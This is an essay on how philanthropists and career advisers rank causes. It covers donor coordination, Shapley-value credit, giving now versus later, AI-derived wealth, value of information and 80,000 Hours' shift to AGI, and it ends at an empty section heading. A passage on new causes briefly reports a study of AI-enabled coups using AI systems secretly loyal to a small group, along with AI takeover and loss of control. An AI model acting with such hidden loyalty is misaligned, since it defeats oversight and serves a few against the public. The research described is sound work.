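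Berger sees the "strategic funder" trap as the main risk. In this trap, a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A funder that backs anything above its bar can defer to people who know more, because it doesn't need its own theory of how to solve the problem. AI safety seems especially exposed to this risk because one funder supplies much of the money and nobody knows which approach will work. Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and is funding a range of approaches. This reduces the danger but is hard to reconcile with taking ownership of the whole problem.

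### Two donors waiting for each other

Alice and Bob each have $1 million. Both value a shared project that needs exactly $1 million and does 10 units of good. Each also has a favourite project that does 6 units of good per $1 million by their own values and none by the other's. If both are willing to pay for the shared project, they pay half each and give the rest to their favourites. The table shows the good done by Alice's values, then by Bob's.

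| | Bob pays | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | 13, 13 | 10, 16 |
| Alice waits | 16, 10 | 6, 6 |

If Alice is sure that Bob will pay, she should wait. If she is sure that he won't, she should pay. Bob is in the same position, so each has a reason to hide their plans. When neither can predict the other, the game has an equilibrium in which each pays with probability 4/7. There is then an 18% chance that both wait and the project they both like best gets nothing. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* warns about this outcome.

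GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) recommends that Alice and Bob tell each other the truth and split the cost. That guarantees each of them 13 units, compared with an average of 11.7 in the guessing game. A reader, Michelle Hutchinson, suggested that donors with similar values could do even better if one of them funded the project and they chose the next-best use of the other's money together.

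### Displacement, splitting and lotteries

One donor's gift *displaces* another's when it leads the other to give less to the same project. In 2014 Good Ventures, which expected to give more than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined, could have waited until the end of the year and topped up each charity to its target. A gift to a particular charity would then have reduced Good Ventures' grant to that charity, so the donor would have been supporting GiveWell's overall allocation, whatever they had intended. Good Ventures instead announced its grants before the giving season.

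In a harder case the same year, a donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity GiveWell recommended. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million, while the donor thought it could use $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, it would have recommended that others give $1 million less, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, so half of the gift displaced other donations and half was additional.

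Good Ventures later adopted a general rule of this kind, called *splitting*, and for a time paid 50% of a charity's funding gap. Open Philanthropy (2016) consulted the economist S. Nageeb Ali, who had not seen the idea before but found it defensible, partly because it doesn't require negotiating with every small donor. The essay *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* questions whether 50% is the best share. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argues that splitting treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it.

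Splitting also protects small donors less than it appears to. Suppose a large funder covers half of a charity's funding gap each year, and unmet needs carry over to the next year. An extra $1,000 now shrinks next year's gap by $1,000, so the funder gives $500 less. The remaining $500 shrinks the following year's gap, so the funder gives $250 less. Over time, the funder withdraws almost the whole $1,000.

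Displacement does little harm if the other funder uses the money well. A donor who displaces $1,000 of Coefficient Giving's money has in effect given $1,000 to whatever Coefficient Giving funds next, which is a fairly good result if the donor shares its priorities but a poor one if the donor rejects them.

A *donor lottery* helps small donors, who individually give too little to justify much research. If 50 people put in $10,000 each and draw one name, the winner decides where all $500,000 goes. Everyone has a 2% chance of directing the whole pot, so each still directs $10,000 on average. The winner can justify spending weeks on the decision and can ask large funders about their plans, while the other 49 don't have to do anything. The lottery is fair to people who disagree about causes, but participants must accept that the winner may fund something they consider worthless.

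### Who gets the credit

Counterfactual impact can give several donors full credit for the same result. In an example from *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on Nuño Sempere's website, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. The joint project needs both donors' money, so each can claim all 15 units if they fund it. Each can claim only 10 for a separate project, although the two separate projects do 20 units in total.

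The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the total so that the shares add up. It averages what each person adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. For two people:

Alice's share = ½ × (value with Alice alone) + ½ × (value with both − value with Bob alone)

For the joint project, each person's Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 15, or 7.5 units. This is less than the 10 units each gets from the separate projects, so people who maximise their Shapley values choose the separate projects.

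Shapley values also divide credit when one donor displaces another. Suppose a charity spends $1 million on nets, and a government agency would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them and has no other use for the money. The charity's counterfactual impact is $500,000 worth of nets and the agency's is zero, so half of the benefit is credited to neither. Their Shapley values are $750,000 and $250,000.

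*Shapley values* goes too far in concluding that donors should maximise Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. Counterfactual impact is the right guide when other people's choices are fixed. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can add 15 units by completing the project or 10 by funding something else, but following the Shapley values would lead her to choose the 10. If their choices are still open, Alice and Bob mainly need to talk to each other.

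Shapley values also depend on who counts as a participant. In another of the essay's examples, an organisation spends $100,000 on reminders that get 500,000 more people vaccinated at government clinics. Its cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one participant and $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies. Shapley values are therefore better for stopping several funders from each claiming full credit for a success, as early backers of a growing charity may do, than for comparing cost-effectiveness.

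### Giving now or later

The same marginal rule applies between years. If returns are logarithmic and a field will have five times as much money later, a dollar now does about five times as much good as a dollar then, ignoring investment growth. If progress grows with the square root of funding, it does about 2.2 times as much. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, reasoned this way in December 2025 and planned to let it guide his donations.

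Supporters of *patient philanthropy* would invest money now and give it away much later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $11.5 million in 50 years. Later donors will also know more, and if most philanthropists give quickly, good opportunities may go unfunded later.

The case for investing now and giving later depends on whether the investments grow faster than the field's funding. At 7% a year, money takes 24 years to grow fivefold. If AI safety funding grows fivefold in three years, an investment would have to return 71% a year to match that growth. Waiting makes more sense for causes that few new donors will enter, and much less for work that has to happen before powerful AI arrives.

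Some AI investments have grown that fast. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $1.5 trillion in November, so a donor who kept the shares might have had nearly four times as much to give. But much of the new philanthropy will also come from those shares. Suppose they are equally likely to double or halve, and AI safety funding moves with them. If they double, a donor who holds them has twice as much to give, but each dollar does half as much good. If they halve, the donor has half as much to give, but each dollar does twice as much good, so the total is the same either way. A donor who holds cash does half as much good in the boom and twice as much in the crash, which averages 1.25 times as much as the donor who holds the shares. This favours selling early, unless a boom also makes AI safety work much more important.

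### How large is the wave of AI wealth?

In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated in May that AI fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. Americans currently give about $600 billion a year to charity. The lower figure assumes that donors spend 10% a year of $370 billion. That total combines the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI (about $220 billion), the 80% of their wealth that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away (about $90 billion), and Anthropic employees' charitable funds, which Ransohoff put at $60 billion. The higher figure assumes that both companies double in value and donors spend 15%.

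Anthropic has since gone public, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a new public benefit fund, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI's offering was still to come in mid-October, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

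These figures are the value of shares, and much of the money may never reach a charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, wouldn't "bet the farm" on the estimate, given the record of earlier billionaire pledges.

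In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, disagreed about how fast donors will spend. Reich said that even in earlier waves of wealth the rich gave only about 1–1.5% a year. He expects many new donors to use donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average, and thought 10% overall was "not a crazy assumption". Reich answered that an average can hide many accounts that pay out almost nothing. Berger also stressed that the total depends on the value of two volatile companies. His figure of about $40 billion a year isn't independent support for Ransohoff's, since the technology news site TNW describes it as essentially the same model, restated by its largest expected beneficiary.

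The disagreement greatly affects whether to give now. The table assumes that a fifth of the new giving goes to AI safety, on top of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, and that returns are logarithmic.

| Share of the $370 billion spent each year | New giving | AI safety funding | Value of a dollar now compared with then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.7 billion | $2.6 billion | 1.4 times |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $5.6 billion | 3 times |
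| 10% | $37 billion | $9.3 billion | 5 times |

Giving now does better in every row, but in the first row a few years of good investment returns would cancel the advantage. The one-fifth share is also a guess. Some of the money can't go to the AI safety groups that might use it best, because evaluators such as METR refuse donations from AI companies and their executives.

### Preparing for money that may not come

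Coefficient Giving's $825 million surge in funding for GiveWell's recommendations is a bet that the expected wave of new donations will arrive. Marginal reasoning implies both this surge and the funder's lower bar for global health. If the last dollar will do less good in a richer future, a funder should spend more now, until the last dollar spent today does only as much good as the last dollar spent later.

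Global health can probably absorb a great deal of money. One contribution to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and Berger notes that the American government cut foreign aid by roughly $40 billion a year in 2025. Programmes that lost that money could use it again. AI safety has no such programmes to restore, so it needs new organisations.

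EA Funds, which runs several effective altruism grantmaking funds, gives this as the reason for replacing its Long-Term Future Fund in 2026. Since 2017 the old fund had made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and concentrates on technical AI safety and governance. It covers pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI. Grants will usually be under $150,000, because a pilot project may depend on its first $25,000 and many large funders don't make grants that small. Anyone can apply, which should turn up projects that no funder had thought to request.

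The fund began with about $1 million, roughly a quarter of what its predecessor gave away in an average year, though it hopes to raise much more. EA Funds admits that it can't create founders, but it hopes that quick, reliable early money will persuade more people to leave safe jobs and try starting organizations. If the expected wave of funding is late or small, those founders will compete for the money that existing groups already depend on. In 2022, charities that had counted on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund suddenly lost that expected funding.

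## Value of information and the search for new causes

A donor can also fund research to improve the ranking of causes, by studying known causes more closely or looking for ones that nobody has listed. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before deciding.

Suppose a dollar given to cause A does 1 unit of good. Cause B has a 5% chance of doing 10 units per dollar and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.5, so a donor who can't learn more gives everything to A. A donor who could learn the truth first would give to B if it works and to A if it doesn't:

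0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45

If the research takes a share *c* of the budget, the rest does 1.45 × (1 − *c*) units of good, which is more than 1 as long as *c* is below 1 − 1/1.45, or 31%. The donor could therefore spend almost a third of the budget on research, even though A will probably turn out to be the right choice.

Real studies make mistakes. In the table, a study is equally likely to be right whether or not B works.

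| Chance the study is right | Chance it favours B | Chance B works if it does | Good per dollar, before research costs | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 1.45 | 31% of the budget |
| 90% | 14% | 32% | 1.31 | 24% |
| 80% | 23% | 17% | 1.17 | 15% |
| 70% | 32% | 11% | 1.03 | 3% |
| 60% | 41% | 7% | 1.00 | nothing |

Even at 90% accuracy, two out of three results in B's favour are false alarms, because B so rarely works. Below about 68% accuracy, the study is worthless because the donor should choose A whatever the result. False alarms reduce the study's value more than misses do. A study that produces no false alarms but misses half the cases where B works is still worth up to 18% of the budget, whereas one that detects every case where B works but also gives a positive result in half the cases where it doesn't is worth nothing.

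The value also shrinks if B can't use much money, as is often the case with new causes. If B has room for only a tenth of the budget, perfect knowledge is worth at most 4% of that budget. The donor's size matters too, since a perfect study that costs $50,000 pays for itself only if the donor has more than about $160,000 to give, unless other donors also use the result.

### Exploring and exploiting

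Often the only way to find out whether a cause is good is to fund it. A funder then has to choose between *exploiting*, or funding the best cause it knows, and *exploring*, or trying causes that are probably worse but might be much better.

Suppose the funder has the same budget every year and a long list of causes like B. Putting a year's budget into one of them reveals whether it works. A trial loses half a unit on average in its first year, but a cause that works does 10 units instead of 1 in every later year. The best plan is to try a new cause each year until one works, and to go back to A if none has worked by the time two years remain.

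| Years available | Total good from always funding A | Total good from exploring first | Chance of finding a better cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 5% |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | 34% |
| 20 | 20 | 78 | 60% |

Exploring is worth far more early on because there is more time to use the findings. Real funders can explore more cheaply than in this example, by reading and making small grants, but they rarely get such a clear answer after a year.

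### How funders investigate causes

In its early years, Open Philanthropy planned about 20 hours for a shallow investigation of a cause and about three months for a deeper one. It said at the time that staff looked for the facts most likely to change their views per hour of work, which is an informal version of the calculation above. Staff also favoured causes for which they had a research plan and suitable people, since they were still learning how to investigate. An early shortlist of seven causes for deeper work included factory farming, labour mobility and open science, but not AI.

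In a medium-depth investigation today, Coefficient Giving reviews the literature, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes exploratory grants. Its older account, *Cause Selection*, calls these "learning grants". They are useful because, as Open Philanthropy repeatedly found, good proposals tend to appear only after a funder has shown that it might pay for them. If a cause seems to offer enough grants above the bar, the funder hires someone to run a programme, but it will stay out of some areas if it can't find the right person. Open Philanthropy moved from exploring towards exploiting around January 2015, as it shifted most of its effort from investigations to hiring and grantmaking.

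Coefficient Giving has turned few of the causes it examined into programmes. It has investigated "hundreds" of causes since 2012 and now has 14 funds. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the share is at most 7%. This figure is rough because one fund can cover several causes and some programmes have closed. The share was higher at first. An early GiveWell list includes about 25 causes given a shallow investigation, and at least five of them later became areas of grantmaking: AI, biosecurity, farm animals, housing and immigration.

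The method worked less well in science. Open Philanthropy's *Update on Investigating Neglected Goals in Biological Research* describes a plan to choose focus areas by the end of 2016. Staff listed about 40 areas of biology and selected 15 using rough figures on disease and funding. Scientific advisers then spent about a month on each field. They learned a lot about the technical problems, but not how much money a field could absorb or how much of the important work would happen anyway. The list of favourites hardly changed.

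The research therefore helped little in choosing between fields, but it led to good grants. One went to Target Malaria, which works on genetically modified mosquitoes. Open Philanthropy guessed that this grant would save lives at a fifth to a twentieth of the cost of malaria nets, though with less confidence. It gave up the original plan and let its advisers look for outstanding grants across about a dozen areas. It was unsure whether hiring specialists in a couple of areas would have worked better.

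Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes similar difficulties in global health. Many new causes are hard to tell apart on tractability, so comparing spending with harm distinguishes them more clearly. Philanthropists were spending about 45 cents on lead for each year of healthy life it destroyed, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. American animal shelters raise about $431 for each animal they take in, while groups working for farm animals raise about one cent per animal farmed. Such ratios can reveal a neglected problem only after someone has measured the harm. Oehlsen concedes that the approach may overlook basic science whose benefits nobody can trace in advance.

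After a decade of in-house research, the funder also invited the public to propose new causes, in *Open Philanthropy’s Cause Exploration Prizes* (Gertler and Smith, 2022). In *Day in the Life*, Mousa (2026), who works on the global health team, describes managing a portfolio of grants outside the existing programmes. Some of these grants may grow into programmes of their own, and current candidates include education in poorer countries and uses of AI to improve health and incomes.

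### Causes nobody has listed

In *Moral Progress and Cause X*, MacAskill (2016) argues that every generation has committed great wrongs that seemed normal at the time, and that ours is unlikely to be the first exception. He gives the example of Aristotle, who spent a lifetime thinking about ethics and still defended slavery, even though he knew that some people called it unjust. MacAskill uses the term *Cause X* for a problem that is among the most important of our time but that we either haven't clearly conceived of or have dismissed for bad reasons.

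EA Forum's *Cause X* gives further reasons to expect that such a cause exists. People have only recently begun to search systematically, the range of possible causes is vast, and effective altruists have already changed their minds about which ones matter most. Even a society with a 95% chance of answering each of 20 moral questions correctly, independently of the others, has only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

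These arguments make it likely that we are overlooking something serious. They are much weaker evidence that a donor could find it and do something about it. Even if Aristotle had recognised that slavery was wrong, he might have had no realistic way to end it. It would also be hard to know when the search had succeeded, because nothing about a cause proves that no better one exists.

Kerry Vaughan proposed three ways to search for new causes. One is to extend moral concern to beings people ignore, such as wild animals, invertebrates or conscious machines. Another is to ask which new technologies could transform the world. The third is to look for *crucial considerations*, facts or arguments that would force people to substantially reassess a cause. The first two lead quickly to familiar candidates, including AI safety itself, so they may be better at reviving dismissed ideas than at finding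 unknown ones.

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) tried a more systematic search, hoping to discover a Cause X every three years. CEARCH's *Longlist of Causes* explains that the organisation began with an existing list, surveyed people and organisations, and used databases of disease and happiness to trace good and bad outcomes back to their causes. The list reached 650 causes, according to *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, a profile by Charity Entrepreneurship, the charity incubator that helped start CEARCH. A team of two researched about 20 of them and judged three especially cost-effective: policies to cut salt consumption, taxes on sugary drinks, and plans to feed people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

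All three may be excellent places to give. CEARCH had raised $262,000. If its donors would otherwise have funded GiveWell's charities, moving $1 million to something about 26% better would make up for that. But a search that starts from disease databases will mostly find better ways to prevent harms that people already consider morally important, such as high blood pressure.

### Three causes that grew out of AI

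The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1964 about whether robots might deserve rights. The *moral status of digital minds* (whether AI systems could be conscious or otherwise matter for their own sake) became a public question in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. In November 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that some AI systems might realistically matter morally in the near future, and that companies should prepare. Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025. Also in 2025, Rethink Priorities developed a model that combines different theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050.

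Funding for work on digital minds came more slowly than ideas. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the area, but in 2024 its main donor, Good Ventures, declined to fund it. Good Ventures had decided not to enter new causes by default, partly because its leaders had limited time and energy for them. Until it reversed its position on digital minds in October 2025, more research by the staff would have had little value, because the donor wasn't going to act on it.

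*AI-enabled concentration of power* is the danger that a small group of people uses AI to seize or keep control. It grew out of an older worry about permanent totalitarian government, which the economist Bryan Caplan discussed in a 2008 essay. The turning point was Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, which described how leaders who no longer need human soldiers and officials could take power with AI systems secretly loyal to them. Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a new profile of the problem near the top of the list, replacing an entry on "stable totalitarianism". 80,000 Hours thought that work on power grabs might be even more important than work on AI takeover because so few people were doing it, but also that closer study might show the problem to be smaller.

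*Gradual disempowerment* is the idea that people could lose their influence bit by bit, without a coup or a rebellion by machines, if AI replaces them as workers, taxpayers and customers. Governments and companies have reasons to look after people partly because they depend on them in those roles. Paul Christiano described a similar slow loss of control in 2019, and Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues named the problem in a January 2025 paper. By June, 80,000 Hours had an article about it.

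By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed power concentration as a core problem. It also listed six "emerging priorities": digital minds, gradual disempowerment, s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), AI-enhanced decision making, space governance and catastrophic misuse of AI. Funding is less advanced than these listings suggest. The Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds includes governance after AGI in its main focus, which could cover power concentration and gradual disempowerment, but it expects only a small minority of its grants to go to digital sentience.

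None of the three seems to have come from a systematic comparison of hundreds of causes. People already thinking about AI followed its consequences further than others had. Concern for digital minds fits the advice to extend moral concern, but philosophers had asked whether such minds matter morally decades before anyone called that advice a method for finding new causes.

This may be a sensible way to search, since a new technology creates problems that no old list could include. But it also biases the results, because if nearly everyone looking for new causes works on AI, they will find AI causes whether or not better ones exist elsewhere. Few people are looking, according to MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), because most are busy with causes they have already chosen. In 2025, 80,000 Hours removed global priorities research from its list of problems to simplify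 the list, though it still considers the work very important.

### Is there time to explore?

In the earlier example, exploring does almost four times as much good as always funding A when 20 years remain, but only 13% more when three years remain. People who expect transformative AI very soon therefore have some reason to stop looking for new causes. MacAskill describes a view that effective altruism found the key problem of our time about ten years early and no longer needs its tools for exploring. For someone confident of that, information about other causes has almost no value, because no likely discovery would change their decision.

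MacAskill thinks it would be surprising if priorities set before a period of enormous change stayed right throughout. He wants about 15% of people in the effective altruism movement to work mainly on newer causes, rising to 30% or more. He accepts that this work is less valuable if AGI is only about three years away. But he doubts that donors should plan mainly for that case, because events would be more chaotic and harder to steer, and the future that people saved might be worth less.

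Training times also matter. MacAskill estimates that students recruited into AI safety in 2025 would need about three years before they could contribute much, by which time the most urgent alignment work might be over. Work on how people and AI systems should share power would still be useful if alignment had succeeded.

A reader replied that movements also need people who stay in one field for years, and that encouraging them to move on too soon wastes their experience. MacAskill's plan partly allows for this. The newer areas have few organisations or training programmes, so he expects most people to take other jobs for now and switch when there is more for them to do.

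Short timelines limit some kinds of exploration more than others. A shallow investigation takes 20 hours, so it is still feasible, while building a field can take a decade. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's argument that the next 12–18 months will largely determine whether organisations working on AI can grow enough in time. This is a reason to fund several small new groups now rather than wait for a confident ranking.

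AI progress could also stall. 80,000 Hours calls its focus on AI a significant bet and says that factory farming or global health might be more promising if the bet is wrong. Donors would then want a list of good causes that don't depend on AI. Fifty shallow investigations would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one person, which is a small expense for a funder that gives away $1 billion a year.

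## Ranking careers and the place of AI risk

A donor can split money among several causes, but most people have one job at a time, and some do it far better than others. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* therefore gives a formula with two factors:

total impact = average impact of the job × personal fit

*Personal fit* is a person's long-run productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. The ranking of causes affects the first factor, because a typical job does more good if it addresses a more pressing problem.

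Fit matters because output varies widely between people in the same field. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of its career guide, cites a study in which the top tenth of people in a field made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. By those figures, the average person in the top tenth produces about 17 times as much as the average person in the bottom half.

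### When the lower-ranked cause is the better choice

A hypothetical chemist is outstanding at tracing lead in food and paint, and could also become a reasonable AI safety researcher. 80,000 Hours scores fit at 4 points for a potential world leader in a field, 2 for someone with some relevant skills and 0 for someone with none. As with the scores for causes, a two-point difference means a factor of ten. The table adds these points to the earlier scores for lead exposure and AI risk, first with the old budgets and then with the latest ones.

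| | Lead exposure | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cause score, old budgets | 23.2 | 27.0 |
| Cause score, latest budgets | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| The chemist's fit | 4 | 2 |
| Total, old budgets | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Total, latest budgets | 25.9 | 24.5 |

With the latest budgets, the chemist should work on lead by a margin of 1.4 points, or a factor of five, even though AI risk still ranks higher as a cause. With the old budgets, the chemist should have chosen AI. 80,000 Hours would call both gaps close, so a better salary or a city the chemist likes could reasonably decide the choice.

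How much personal fit should count in choosing a career depends on how widely causes differ. *The Three Axes of Success* (Chen, 2026) rates options from 0 to 5 on scale, neglectedness, tractability and fit, then multiplies the ratings. With a fit of 4 for both, an AI safety internship scores 180 and testing housing for lead scores 128. If fit for the internship drops to 2, its score falls to 90, below that of lead testing. On such a short scale, fit easily outweighs the choice of cause, but someone who thinks causes differ a thousandfold should rarely choose on the basis of fit.

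The formula also leaves out the person who would otherwise take the job. Suppose an average employee in either field does 10 units of good a year. In the lead job, the chemist would do 30 units and the runner-up 10, so the chemist adds 20. In the AI job, the chemist would do 10 and the runner-up 9, so the chemist adds only 1. (The runner-up will do some good elsewhere, which adds a little more in both cases.) But if the AI job would otherwise stay empty, the chemist adds all 10. The value of an average recruit therefore depends heavily on whether a field is short of people.

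### Predicting fit and investing in skills

80,000 Hours says a person may well have 100 times the impact in a job that fits better, but people can rarely predict differences that large. In the research its career guide cites, structured interviews were the best selection method, and they had a correlation of only 0.42 with later performance. Years of experience had a correlation of 0.07.

If output follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the top tenth of people produce half of it, someone at the 98th percentile on the best test should expect to produce about 2.5 times the average, and someone at the 2nd percentile about 0.3 times. The difference is roughly ninefold, so the tenfold advantage in the chemist's case is about as much as a good test could justify. A complete lack of motivation or basic skills is easier to spot and can justify a larger gap.

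80,000 Hours recommends testing your fit for a career in small steps before committing to it. A person might read for a few hours, talk to people in the field, try a project for one to four weeks, and only then consider a degree or a long placement.

*Career capital* is whatever puts a person in a better position to do good later. 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* divides it into skills, connections, credentials and savings, and gives it more weight early in a career. Its value depends on how long a person has to use it. Two years of training that doubles a person's yearly output is worthwhile over 20 years, since it yields the equivalent of 36 years of untrained work instead of 20. If only the next three years matter, it yields the equivalent of two years instead of three. People who expect transformative AI soon should therefore be more reluctant to start a long degree.

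### How AI reached the top of the list

80,000 Hours began with global health, according to its co-founder Todd, and later moved to pandemics and AI. It has ranked AI risk first since 2016. According to its *How to make a difference*, 80,000 Hours wrote that year that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes, with huge benefits and new existential risks. Effective Altruism Concepts records that only two other areas were fully "recommended" at the time: promoting effective altruism and researching priorities.

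For nine years, 80,000 Hours ranked AI first but kept advising people about many other problems. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced a narrower focus for three reasons: AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, laws and norms for it were still unsettled, and 80,000 Hours was well placed to help people act in time. The organisation would keep its old articles online but do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and its job board would become more selective about such jobs.

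The first reason has since weakened slightly. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It did not change the strategy, and a delay of a few years would not undermine the other two reasons.

80,000 Hours replaced its separate categories of problem with one ranking in June 2025 and began treating nuclear weapons as part of great power conflict. By May 2026 it considered the existential dangers of advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026). It argued that AI was advancing rapidly, could transform the world before people were ready, and might end in extinction or a permanent loss of control. It also argued that few people were working on these dangers and that institutions could still be influenced.

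In September 2026, the 80,000 Hours list began with loss of control over AI and extreme concentration of power, followed by engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. A separate section listed six "emerging priorities".

80,000 Hours says this ranking depends on its views on AGI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain bets. Without those views, factory farming and global health would rank higher. If animals also didn't count morally, global health might come first. But someone who cares only about people alive today and expects AGI by 2030 could still put AI and pandemics at the top.

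### Criticism of the 2025 decision

80,000 Hours (2025) also announced the change on the EA Forum, where many readers objected. One, who worked on AI full-time, thought a central organisation should not choose a single cause when it is so uncertain which is most important. The same reader cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have joined a movement that left out their favourite cause. Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's website, accepted that the audience might shrink but hoped that urgency would attract others, such as older professionals. Koehler also argued that careers differ so much in impact that steering people towards AI could still do more good.

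Another reader wanted 80,000 Hours to start a sister organisation for AI and keep its broad service, which had built trust over thirteen years. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website, but that the main question was how to use the people and the site they already had. The site did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Their reply explains the choice but doesn't address the reader's concern about what would be lost. 80,000 Hours said that careers in other causes would become more neglected, and pointed readers to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

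Organisers of student groups had been sending beginners to 80,000 Hours for advice on any cause, and one compared doing so now to a "bait and switch". Staff suggested offering students several advisory services and explaining each one's position. Another reader thought the change made things more honest, since the advice had already favoured AI. I think that is a persuasive defence of the announcement, but it doesn't help a student who wants expert advice on farm animals.

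Some critics focused on how the organisation had decided. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* said the change might be justified but that there had been too little transparency and consultation. Koehler responded to the charge that 80,000 Hours was treating cause prioritization as finished by saying that every organisation has to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. The forum user untanglerfish proposed a public commitment to return to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to look for signs that the strategy was failing but set no such level. A fixed test would have been useful, because staff hired to work on AI will find it harder to conclude that AI was the wrong choice.

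### Counting changed careers

For years 80,000 Hours measured its success in "significant plan changes". Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defined one as a shift of at least 20% in someone's plans that was plausibly due to the organisation. By the end of 2013, 80,000 Hours had found 107, more than 60 of them through its own survey. People who answer such a survey are likely to be those who found the advice useful, and few can say what they would have done without it.

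The count also gave small and large changes equal value, so the organisation began to weight them. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* distinguishes small changes, scored as "1s", from large ones, scored as "10s". The organisation expects about a tenth of the 1s to become 10s within a few years. If so, 100 new 1s would eventually be worth 190 points, more than half of them from ten people, so the total depends on a forecast about a few careers.

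More recently, 80,000 Hours (2025) knew of 142 people who had found a job or other position through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that a survey of 91 organisations found about 181 more placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates came from the board.

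A placement is easier to verify than a changed plan, but the person might have found the job anyway, or the employer might have hired someone just as good. The headhunting service uses a stricter test. From 2023 to mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that the search had helped bring about, or about one for every twenty searches. In 15 of these, the employer had not already been considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. None of these figures measures how much good the people did once hired.

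The organisation has also published evidence against some of its own work. It spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then concluded that attracting promising people this way cost more than it wanted, and reduced this spending.

### Are people scarcer than money?

Estimates of the AI safety workforce differ widely because they cover different work. Rough guesses from 80,000 Hours in 2026 put the number of people working on AI risk as a whole variously at "less than 10,000" and "only a few thousand", and the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000. For many other AI risks, the guess was in the tens.

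On the scoring system for causes, 1,000 workers give a neglectedness score of 6, while the field's expected funding in 2026 gives 3.5. The scores differ partly because they define the field differently, since much of the money goes to people outside alignment and control. With 10,000 workers the score is 4, which removes most of the gap.

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' headhunters could produce 10 to 20 lists of candidates a week in mid-2025 and mainly lacked good jobs to fill. The organization received 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. Employers also told it that its job board was sending them more weak applicants than before.

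These observations are consistent if the shortage is of experienced people. A field can have thousands of hopeful beginners and still lack founders, managers and grantmakers, and without those people it can't create jobs for the beginners. Money is then a weak substitute for someone who can start an organisation, but it is still useful for hiring the people that person would manage. So even if AI safety is "talent-constrained", an entry-level post would not necessarily stay empty if a particular graduate didn't take it.

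### The limits of career advice

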